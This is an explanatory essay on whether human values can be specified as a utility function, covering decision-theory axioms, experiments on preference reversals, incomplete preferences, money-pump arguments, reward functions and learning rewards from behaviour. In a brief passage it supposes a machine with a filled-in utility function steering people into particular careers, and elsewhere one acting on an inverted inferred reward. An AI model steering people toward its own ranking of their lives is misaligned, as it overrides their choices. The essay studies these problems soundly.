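# Specifying human values as a utility function, and whether concepts such as fairness and reciprocity are a better grounding

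## What does it mean to write human values as a utility function?

A utility function is a rule that assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the person prefers the gamble with the higher average number, weighted by probability. Economists use utility functions to describe and predict what people choose, while designers of AI systems use them to specify what a machine should bring about. Writing human values as a utility function would mean finding such a rule for states of the world, exact enough for a machine to act on and close enough to what people care about that they would accept the results.

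Nobody could write a utility function for human values as a list of every outcome and its score, because even thirty yes-or-no facts about a situation combine into more than a billion possible outcomes. A designer instead has to pick the features that matter and either write a formula for combining them or have a machine learn the formula from data. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) separates the technical question of how to encode values in a machine from the normative question of which values it would be right to encode. A utility function is a format for encoding values and doesn't settle which ones to encode.

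### Preferences, outcomes and gambles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it is a particular person's evaluation, unlike the claim that X is simply better, and comparative because it always relates two things, unlike the claim that X is good. Someone who ranks X and Y equally is indifferent between them.

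An outcome is one way things could turn out, described in enough detail to cover whatever the person cares about. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. A gamble, which textbooks often call a lottery, is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to 1. An outcome that is certain counts as a gamble with one possible result.

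If a person can compare every pair of outcomes in a finite set, and the rankings are never circular, then the outcomes can be ordered from worst to best, perhaps with ties. Any numbers that preserve this order can serve as a utility function. Economists call such a function ordinal. It is of little use for choices involving risk, because average utilities are meaningful only if the distances between the numbers are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with two fifty-fifty gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if only the order of the numbers counts, the 5 can be replaced with a 10, and then the second gamble has the higher average, 5 against 3.

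Economists once explained those distances by taking utility to be a quantity of pleasure and supposing that people prefer whatever yields more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences recounts, Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 brought magnitudes back, but they started from preferences and constructed numbers to fit. In this modern sense, a holiday has more utility for a person because she prefers it, rather than the reverse.

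### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern identified four axioms that a person's preferences among gambles must satisfy for a utility function to represent them.

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the same holds for "at least as good as".
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as getting B for certain.
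- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, she also finds a gamble between B and some third thing at least as good as the same gamble with A in B's place.

Continuity is perhaps the strangest of these axioms at first. It implies that a person would risk any outcome, however bad, for even a modest gain if the chance of the bad outcome were small enough. Many people say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny chance of death. The idea behind independence is that what two gambles have in common should not affect which one a person prefers. People do violate these axioms, sometimes for reasons that seem sensible.

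What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved is that a person's preferences among gambles satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. To get the expected utility of a gamble, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + …

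The function is unique up to a positive linear transformation. Multiplying all its values by the same positive constant and adding another constant produces a function that describes the same preferences.

### Putting a number on a day off

A person might prefer a week's holiday to a day off, and a day off to nothing. We can give the holiday a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. Both numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 that the Celsius scale gives to the freezing and boiling points of water. To find the utility of the day off, we let her choose between the day off and a gamble that gives her the holiday if she wins and nothing if she loses, and we vary her chance of winning. She takes the gamble at 90% and the day off at 5%. By continuity, she is indifferent at some chance in between, say 30%. The expected utility of that gamble is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so the day off also has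 a utility of 0.3.

That number also lets us work out what she should choose in cases she has not yet faced. Suppose she is offered a coin toss that gives her the day off on heads and nothing on tails. By independence, she can replace the day off with the 30% chance of the holiday, since she finds them equally good, and the coin toss becomes a 15% chance of the holiday. She should therefore prefer a 20% chance of the holiday to the coin toss. This substitution is also the core of the proof. If we calibrate every outcome against the best and the worst, we can reduce any gamble, however complicated, to some chance of the best outcome.

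Now replace u with 10 + 20u.

| Option | u | 10 + 20u |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Coin toss for the day off | 0.15 | 13 |
| 20% chance of the holiday | 0.2 | 14 |
| Day off, or a 30% chance of the holiday | 0.3 | 16 |
| Week's holiday | 1 | 30 |

Both columns have the same order and the same indifferences. The holiday scores more than three times as much as the day off on the original scale but less than twice as much on the new one, so neither ratio is a fact about her, and neither is the zero point. The ratio between gaps is the same on both scales. The step from day off to holiday is 7/3 the size of the step from nothing to day off (0.7 to 0.3 on the original scale, 14 to 6 on the new one).

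The same freedom means that we can't compare two people by their utilities alone. Suppose Ana and Ben have identical preferences over these outcomes, and one will get a holiday and the other a day off. If we use the scale from 0 to 1 for both, the total is 1.3 whoever gets the holiday. Using the other scale for Ben, which describes his preferences just as well, makes the total 30.3 if he gets the holiday and 17 if Ana does. Their preferences don't show whether the holiday is a dream come true for one of them and only the least bad option for the other. Anyone who wants to add utilities across people has to make a further assumption, for instance that everybody's best outcome counts as 1 and everybody's worst as 0. That assumption is a judgement about how to weigh people against each other, and it can't be derived from data about which gambles they prefer.

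### Choice, welfare and values

Constructing a utility function starts from preferences, and writers have used that word to mean what a person chooses, what is good for her, or what she values. These can easily differ. A man who boards the wrong bus has chosen a bus he doesn't want to be on. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger accepts some harm to herself for something she values more.

In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen complained about the confusion in a theory where a single preference ordering is supposed to represent a person's interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done, and his actual behaviour. Sen remarks that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes the passage.

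Economists who hold a revealed preference theory define preference by choice. This has the technical advantage of making completeness automatic, because a person who faces two options has to end up with one of them. But it also implies that a man who boards the wrong bus by mistake prefers that bus. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that, together with the person's beliefs, helps to explain a choice. In *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) also rejects defining preference by choice, as well as by expected advantage. He takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, which covers everything the person finds relevant, including but not limited to her own advantage.

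What is good for a person is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about it. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) contrasts theories on which people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer with "objective list" theories, on which they are well off to the extent that they have goods such as health, education and friendship, whether or not they prefer them. It also notes that philosophers and welfare economists often assume that choices reliably reveal preferences. If that assumption and the preference theory are both true, whatever people choose is good for them. This is hard to believe when their choices rest on false information. Gabriel adds the case of people who live with poverty or discrimination and lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. A machine that judged their welfare by these modest choices would give them little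 and wrongly conclude that it had served them well.

Values are broader still. They include ideals for other people and for the world, and standards that a person holds but fails to meet. People often express them in words such as "cruel" and "generous", which both describe and evaluate. A function that fits someone's choices perfectly may still miss all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* makes a similar point about a related theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives a person's probabilities as well as her utilities from her preferences. Her preferences could satisfy Savage's axioms yet have little connection with what she believes and desires. The note also suggests that the most likely explanation for such orderly preferences is that these probabilities and utilities do reflect her real beliefs and desires. That seems likely for someone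 who deliberates carefully, though steady habit could also produce orderly choices.

A designer writing down "human utility" has to decide whether the numbers should represent people's choices, their welfare or their values. The mathematics is the same in each case, so it doesn't help with the decision.

### Why AI design adopted the formalism

An optimiser searches possible actions or plans for the one that scores best. If each outcome has a single numerical score, the optimiser can compare any two plans and weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. If the score varies smoothly, it can also calculate which small adjustment would raise the score. It cannot do any of this with an instruction to be decent or considerate until someone turns the instruction into a number or finds another way to compare plans.

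*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of the approach, traces it to rational choice theory, a tradition in economics that models people as maximising the satisfaction of their preferences. In that tradition, a utility function is "a quantity that can be maximized", and theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's support this view. The paper separates two claims that AI researchers often accept together: that people behave roughly as utility maximisers, and that rational agents, including machines, should be utility maximisers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem establishes neither claim. It shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented by a utility function, but not that people satisfy those axioms or that machines should. It also doesn't favour one set of preferences over another, so even a sadist whose preferences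 are consistent has a utility function.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system improves by trial and error, the score usually takes the form of a reward function, a rule that gives the system a number at each step. Training adjusts the system to make the total as large as possible. A cleaning robot might receive 1 for each patch of dirt it removes, lose 10 for each vase it breaks and lose 0.1 for each minute it takes. A half-hour run with 20 clean patches and no breakages totals 20 − 3 = 17. A hastier run of the same length, with 28 clean patches and one broken vase, totals 28 − 10 − 3 = 15, so training favours the careful run. If the designer had set the penalty for a vase at 5, the hasty run would have totalled 20, and training would have favoured it instead. The reward function sets a rate of exchange between vases and dirt even if nobody gave that rate much thought.

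A utility function scores a whole outcome, while a reward function scores each step. The total reward over a run can serve as the utility of that run, but a utility function cannot always be converted into a reward function. Designers commonly let the reward depend only on the present situation and the action taken in it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such rewards cannot express some preferences about how events unfold over time.

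Designers can specify the reward function in advance or build a system that learns one from examples of human behaviour or feedback from people. Gabriel argues that both approaches raise unsettled questions of value, since designers who take the second must still choose the data the system learns from and justify that choice.

Why is a utility function for human values so hard to specify when the mathematics of utility functions is so tidy? Would designers do better to start from concepts that people already apply without a definition, such as deprivation, satisfaction, empathy, fairness and reciprocity?

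## Do human preferences have the structure a utility function needs?

A utility function can represent someone's preferences among gambles only if those preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have tested whether people's preferences do, and the results depend heavily on how the experimenter asks the question. People break the axioms in regular ways under some conditions and rarely under others. They seem to have no settled preference between some options.

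### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed a thought experiment in which people choose between gambles A and B, and then between gambles C and D.

| Gamble | Chance of 5 million | Chance of 1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people take A, because it makes them millionaires for certain. They then take D, because 10% is hardly less than 11% and the prize is five times as large. No utility function over these prizes can produce both choices. Someone who prefers A to B must have

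u(1m) > 0.89 × u(1m) + 0.10 × u(5m) + 0.01 × u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 × u(1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u(1m) > 0.10 × u(5m) + 0.01 × u(0).

If she also prefers D to C, she must have

0.10 × u(5m) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1m) + 0.89 × u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 × u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 × u(5m) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1m).

This contradicts the earlier result. The contradiction arises for every possible u, however much she values money or dislikes risk. She violates the independence axiom. A and B share an 89% chance of a million, C and D share an 89% chance of nothing, and the two choices are otherwise the same.

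Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is fragile. When the prizes were hypothetical, people chose A and D about three times as often as they made the opposite mistake of choosing B and C. When the prizes were real, B and C were slightly more common. The size of the prizes matters too. In a representative Dutch sample, 34% of people chose A and D when they imagined winning millions, but only 18.5% did so for real prizes of up to about $28. Among students in a laboratory playing for the same small prizes, the figure was 7%.

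Choosing B and C also violates independence, so we can't infer that real money makes people obey the axioms. Allais's design takes 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize and gives 10 to the top prize and 1 to the bottom. When experimenters split the probability about evenly, the opposite violation is often more common. In one such experiment, with real prizes of up to about $23, 56% of the 155 participants made the opposite pair of choices and 3% made Allais's. Random error would not produce such a lopsided result. Blavatskyy and colleagues also found that larger prizes make the Allais pattern more likely, especially if the prizes are real. Expected utility theory may therefore describe people's choices least accurately when the stakes are highest.

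Allais devised a related example, now called the common-ratio effect. People who prefer the safer of two gambles often switch to the riskier one when the chance of winning each shrinks by the same factor. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* (DeKay, Schley and colleagues, 2016) reports seven studies, with 2,391 participants, that challenge earlier findings that such effects vanish when people expect to play a gamble many times.

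### Preferences that depend on the question

The wording of Allais's choices affects people's answers even when the prizes and probabilities stay the same. In 1989 the economist John Conlisk gave 236 students the choices in their basic form, and 44% of them chose A and D. He gave another 212 students a version in which the gambles unfold in stages, and only 11% did. For example, C and D might each give an 11% chance of reaching a second round, where C pays a million for certain and D pays 5 million with a probability of 10 in 11. This makes it easier to see that C and D differ in the same way as A and B. Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, eliminated the pattern in a similar way, by splitting the outcomes in the description.

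A person with a fixed utility function would choose the same gambles under either description. People's answers alone don't establish that the staged version brings out what they really prefer and the basic version confuses them, though this may be right.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people can reverse their ranking of two bets when they name a price instead of choosing. Each pair in their experiment had a safe bet, with a high chance of a modest win, and a long shot, with a low chance of a bigger win. The two bets had about the same average payoff. Participants chose one bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 participants, 127 asked a higher price for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

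The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that better controls, including real payments, would make the effect disappear. In one of their pairs, the safe bet gave 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, while the long shot gave 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. The average payoffs are $3.86 and $3.85. In their 1979 results, people who had chosen a safe bet put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time when the payoffs were hypothetical, and 70% of the time when they were real. With real payoffs, people who had chosen the long shot reversed only about one time in eight. A common explanation is that people naming a price in dollars start from the size of the prize, while people choosing between bets focus more on their chance of winning.

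In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for violations of transitivity using five gambles, which ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4. He drew the chances as slices of a wheel so that small differences were hard to see. From 18 Harvard students he selected eight whose choices had tended to be circular in a trial session, and he showed them each pair of gambles 20 times. Six of the eight mostly chose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the series, but the better odds when the gambles came from opposite ends. Because the experiment used so few people, selected for this tendency, it shows that circular choice can happen but not how common it is. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that such data are often compatible with rankings that are transitive at any one time but vary from trial to trial.

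These experiments suggest that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. They don't need to do this to prefer $10 to $5, but choosing between a safe bet and a long shot requires some way of trading odds against money, which people may not have until they need it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately by each value she cares about, combines these evaluations into an overall ranking that may have gaps, and then acts on the ranking. In this model, preference reversals could arise at the combining stage, where being asked for a price leads her to give the prize more weight. A researcher who asks people for prices could then arrive at a different utility function from one who asks them to choose, even though each function fits the data it was based on.

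### Hard choices

People may also fail to rank two options however carefully they think. Suppose a student is deciding between a career in law and a career in music, and she prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, even a small improvement to the legal job would make her prefer it. If the law firm then offers her $500 more a year, she will prefer this to its first offer, but she may still not prefer it to music, in which case she was not indifferent to begin with. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and they call the two careers incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

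Her preferences are reasonable, but no utility function can represent them. If "no preference" means equal utility, then u(law) = u(music) = u(law with a raise), so the raise is worth nothing to her. But she prefers the law job with the raise to the same job without it. The blog post *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same point with someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them.

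Perhaps she doesn't know enough about her future in either career, or about what she cares about most. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose work Goodman (2021) sets out in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, answers this with a case where ignorance seems impossible. Someone tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and has to say which is tastier to her. She is the authority on that question, and she may find neither tastier, both before and after whipped cream improves the pie. This answer assumes that people know exactly how much they enjoy things, which one could doubt. It is also hard to apply to careers, since nobody can sample two whole careers before choosing. Still, it is hard to believe that there is an exact ranking behind every hard choice which the chooser has failed to notice, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people's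 preferences are incomplete.

Chang thinks that options in a hard choice are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She uses "incommensurable" more narrowly than other philosophers, for options that have no common unit of measurement, and she points out that these can be easy to compare. For example, watching television and falling in love have no common unit, but few people would struggle to choose between them. Chang thinks that a person whose other reasons run out can create a new one by committing herself to one of the options, as the student might by resolving to be a musician. A machine could pick a career for the student at random, but it couldn't make that commitment for her. Goodman concludes that AI systems cannot and should not settle such choices.

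### Representing preferences with gaps

A set of utility functions can describe the student even if a single one can't. Suppose law scores 8 for security and 3 for creativity, while music scores 3 for security and 8 for creativity. The raise brings law's security score to 8.5. The student isn't sure how to weigh security against creativity, so we give her two functions with different weights.

| Career | 70% security, 30% creativity | 30% security, 70% creativity |
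|---|---|---|
| Law | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Law with a raise | 6.85 | 4.65 |
| Music | 4.5 | 6.5 |

We then say that she prefers one option to another only if every function in the set scores the first higher. Both functions favour the raise, so she prefers law with a raise to law without one. They disagree about whether music is better than law, so she has no preference between those two. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. AI researchers have other formats for the same purpose, such as rewards with a separate number for each value.

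Sets of functions also help with gambles. Suppose a coin toss will decide the student's career. With the first coin, heads means law and tails means music. With the second, heads means music with a raise and tails means law with a raise. Whichever way the toss goes, she doesn't prefer the second coin's outcome to the first's, because a raise isn't enough to settle her choice between law and music. Yet the second coin gives her the same chance of each career, with a raise added. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she should prefer the second coin. The set of functions implies the same preference, since both functions give the second coin a higher expected utility.

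A partial order doesn't always determine what the student should do, so she also needs a rule for choosing when she has no preference. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) proposes such a rule and argues that rational preferences need not be complete.

### Money pumps

Other philosophers think that gaps and circles in someone's preferences are faults, which a rational person would correct. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends this view by describing how such preferences can cost a person money. In his opening example, a university dean in 1955 can offer a candidate a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the extra prestige costs him only a little pay. But he prefers assistant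 to full, because that difference in pay is large. He starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to switch to assistant, $20 to switch to associate and $20 to switch back to full, so he ends up with the job he started with and $60 less.

A candidate who knows the dean's plan can avoid this. He foresees that if he becomes an associate professor, he will buy back the full professorship, so he stops after the first trade. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep his full professorship for a small fee. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to exchange the full professorship for the associate post, and if he refuses that too, for the assistant post. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take the assistant post over the full professorship. At the second offer, he would therefore take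 the associate post, which he prefers to the assistant post. So if he refuses to pay, he will become an associate professor, and he would rather pay the small fee and remain a full professor. He pays, although he could have kept the full professorship for free by turning down every offer.

A similar argument can be made against incomplete preferences. Suppose the student has the legal job with the raise. Someone offers her the music career in exchange, and she might accept because she has no preference between the two. The same person then offers her the legal job without the raise for the music career, and she might accept again. She has now lost $500 a year. But her preferences don't require her to accept either trade, so Gustafsson constructs a longer series of offers. In that series, a person who avoids any step that could leave her worse off and couldn't leave her better off has to pay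 at the start. The argument relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which says that the rational choice depends only on what can still happen. Offers the student has already refused are therefore irrelevant.

Elliott Thornley rejects that assumption for AI systems in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). An agent can follow the policy of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. The student who gave up law with a raise would then refuse law without it and stay in music. This doesn't require her to act against any preference, because she doesn't prefer law without the raise to music. Thornley proves that any agent can follow the policy without acting against its preferences if it knows in advance which trades it will face and its strict preferences are transitive. Gustafsson would say that the better legal job is a sunk cost once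 she has given it up, and that it is odd for it to affect her later choices. That may be a good objection to the student's rationality, but people could still build a machine that follows the policy.

Thornley also examines the "coherence theorems" that writers on AI safety often cite, and finds that none of them establishes what those writers claim, which is that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse for it in some way and better in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, has nothing to do with exploitation. Money-pump arguments do, but they need extra assumptions.

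Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* defines a formal rule for agents with incomplete preferences that choose among whole plans, and shows that an agent following it never takes a series of actions that foreseeably leaves it worse off. A reader objects in the comments that such an agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that the agent might pick a different plan if it faced the same choice afresh, which an agent with a fixed strict preference would not do. The objection still matters to anyone who mainly cares what the agent does after it commits to a plan.

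Planning of this kind matters because simpler rules can fail. *Why Not Subagents?* considers an agent that refuses any trade that scores lower on at least one of its utility functions. Suppose a student who follows this rule has the legal job without the raise. She could trade it for music, then trade music for the legal job with the raise. But the first trade scores lower on one of her functions, so she refuses it and misses out on the raise. The post concludes that agents which avoid such losses must maximise utility, but a reply points out that refusing these trades is only one rule for handling incomplete preferences, and that other rules don't have the problem.

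Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, is sceptical about every stage of the argument from exploitation to utility maximisation. According to Harris's summary, Bales denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility, and that we could predict what a utility maximiser would do. He argues in part that maximising expected utility can take a lot of resources and bring only limited benefits. An agent that would face a money pump once in a million decisions might do better to accept the occasional loss than to check all its preferences for consistency.

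These replies weaken the argument against cyclic preferences less than the argument against incomplete ones. Thornley's policy can't help the candidate without making him act against his preferences. If he has refused both the fee and the associate post, the policy forbids him to take the assistant post, because he likes it less than the associate post. He would have to remain a full professor, although he would prefer to be an assistant professor. The student faces no such conflict. Gustafsson's arguments for the remaining axioms of transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. If money pumps don't show that preferences must be complete, the case for those axioms is weaker too, and his arguments don't show that someone who chooses A and D in Allais's problem is irrational.

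Gustafsson doesn't think completeness demands too much of a limited mind. A calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum in advance, and a person could likewise have a procedure for ranking any two options when needed. He is describing what rationality requires, so experiments can't refute him. But a calculator gives the same total however one enters the numbers, while the people in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment ranked the same bets differently depending on what they were asked. If a designer fills the gaps in such people's preferences, the machine will favour some outcomes over others before those people have formed a preference between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that such a machine might steer people into particular careers because its utility function ranks those careers highest.

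### Promises and whole histories

Reward functions have a further limitation. Suppose a hospital robot visits patient 1 or patient 2 in the morning, promises to return in the afternoon, and can visit only one of them each time. The robot should go back to whichever patient it saw. Call the morning rewards m₁ and m₂ and the afternoon rewards a₁ and a₂, and suppose that each reward depends only on the time of day and the patient. If the robot saw patient 1 in the morning, keeping the promise must bring a higher total than breaking it:

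m₁ + a₁ > m₁ + a₂, so a₁ > a₂.

If it saw patient 2, then

m₂ + a₂ > m₂ + a₁, so a₂ > a₁.

No choice of rewards satisfies both conditions. The designer can solve the problem by giving the robot a memory of its promise and letting the afternoon reward depend on it. Rewards of this kind work only if the description of the present situation includes everything in the past that matters, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain. They suggest formats better suited to such cases, including reward machines, which keep track of what has happened and change the reward accordingly.

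A utility function can avoid the difficulty by assigning a number to the whole day, or to a whole history of the world. A defender of utility functions could answer the earlier objections the same way. In Allais's problem, winning nothing after turning down a certain million is arguably a different outcome from winning nothing in a gamble that would probably have failed anyway, since only the first brings bitter regret. Suppose a million has a utility of 1, five million 1.2, ordinary nothing 0 and regretful nothing −2. Then the expected utility is 1 for A and 0.99 for B, and 0.12 for D and 0.11 for C, so preferring both A to B and D to C is no longer a contradiction.

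This is a sensible description of many people who choose A and D, but the method works just as well for behaviour that makes no sense, and even for something that does nothing at all. We can give the professor a function whose highest score goes to the history in which he pays the dean $60 and ends up where he started. Under that function, he gets exactly what he wants and nobody has exploited him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One function that fits this behaviour assigns more utility to an apple than to an orange, while another assigns 1 to that exact sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. We can construct similar functions that fit all twelve purchases perfectly and on which the next purchase is an apple, an orange or a lawnmower.

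A utility function over whole histories can match any behaviour, but only because it rules nothing out. We can't use it to predict what a person will do next or to identify a mistake. It also doesn't represent the student's lack of a preference between law and music. If she picks law, we can give that history the higher number, but this only records her decision, and on another day she might have picked music.

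To make the function informative again, we have to restrict which differences between outcomes can affect its value. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if a rational person would have to be indifferent between them. He discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but would go mountaineering if the only alternative were staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences look circular until we distinguish staying at home from staying at home out of cowardice. That distinction seems fair, whereas it seems absurd to distinguish an apple bought first from an otherwise identical apple bought third. But this is a judgement about what people can reasonably care about, and we can't make it from their choices alone.

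## Can the function be recovered from what people choose and say?

A machine might learn a utility function from evidence about people, so that nobody has to write one by hand. The evidence could be people's everyday behaviour, their choices between two options a researcher shows them, or their own account of what they want. In every case, the machine also needs an assumption about how people's wants lead to what they do and say, and the evidence can't supply that assumption.

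### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer provides a reward function and the system works out how to act. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes a person's actions and works out which reward function would explain them. This has an advantage over copying her actions, because a system with the right reward function can achieve her goals better than she does, or in situations she has never faced.

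The system needs to assume some link between rewards and actions. It might assume that people always take the action with the highest reward. A more common assumption is noisy rationality, which means that people make random mistakes, but make large ones less often than small ones. Both assumptions fail when someone makes the same mistake over and over. Suppose that every evening Priya sets an alarm for 6 a.m. so that she can go for a run, and every morning she turns it off and goes back to sleep. After hundreds of these mornings, a system that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she prefers sleeping to running, and it will have to find some other explanation for the alarms.

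Most people would say Priya wants to run but gives too much weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose a run is worth 3 to her and a lie-in is worth 1, but the benefits of the run all come later in the day. She counts anything that isn't immediate at a quarter of its value. In the evening both options are in the future, so she compares 0.75 with 0.25 and sets the alarm. In the morning the lie-in is immediate, so she compares 0.75 with 1 and stays in bed.

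This explanation has two parts, a reward function and a rule that turns it into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule a planner. The planner includes all of a person's skill, bias and carelessness. A machine has to infer both parts from the behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming that the machine is given what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

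Even then, any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the behaviour the machine observed. Priya might want to run, to sleep or to become an admiral, and for each want, some planner would lead her to set alarms and turn them off.

Three such explanations are especially simple. Each fits everything Priya does.

| Planner | Reward | What a machine serving this reward would do |
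|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: acts the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Priya does at each moment, 0 for anything else | Keep her setting alarms and turning them off |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Priya does at each moment, 0 for anything else | Stop her setting alarms, or stop her turning them off |

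With the indifferent planner, Priya wants nothing and acts from habit. With the greedy planner, she is perfectly rational and loves every detail of her routine. With the anti-greedy planner, she hates every detail of it and always picks the option she likes least.

The sensible explanation also has an opposite, in which a run is worth −3, a lie-in is worth −1, and Priya does the same calculation but chooses the lower number. In the evening the run comes to −0.75 and the lie-in to −0.25, so she sets the alarm. In the morning the run still comes to −0.75 but the lie-in comes to −1, so she stays in bed. Both explanations predict the same choices, but a machine that acted on this one would try to keep her from ever running.

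A machine can't protect against having the wrong reward function by choosing a cautious plan. Suppose the best possible plan scores 1 and the worst −1, and the machine picks one that scores 0.4, which is 0.6 short of the best. If the true reward function is the negative of the one it used, the plan scores −0.4, which is 1.4 short of the best. The two shortfalls add up to 2 for any plan, so under at least one of the two functions the plan falls short by 1 or more, which is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

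### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. One might hope to rule out Priya the admiral in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If a planner and reward function fit Priya's behaviour, a program containing both can produce that behaviour by running the planner on the reward function, which adds perhaps a line of code. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Adding a line or two to that shortest program gives any of the three explanations in the table, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Simplicity also doesn't rule out the opposite of the sensible explanation, since the two differ by a pair of minus signs.

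The sensible explanation is probably longer than those in the table, because it has to specify where Priya goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for things. A full account would have to state how strong the effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture this part of the argument but don't prove it. They also acknowledge that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but they would already have to know which explanation is sensible. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

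### What a normative assumption adds

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a real preference or a real mistake. One might be that Priya's plans in the evening are better evidence of what she wants than her actions when half asleep. A machine with that assumption would choose the sensible explanation. Someone else might think that she wants to sleep and that setting the alarm is the mistake, made out of guilt, and another year of watching her wouldn't show which explanation is right.

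People disagree about which choices are mistakes, even in very simple cases. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices in Allais's gambles were rational. People gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

Asking Priya what she wants would help, but her answer is also behaviour. A greedy planner with a reward for saying "I want to run" would give the same answer. To treat the answer as evidence of what she wants, the machine has to assume that she means what she says and knows what she wants. This is reasonable in most conversations, though less so when people are embarrassed or have never thought about the question.

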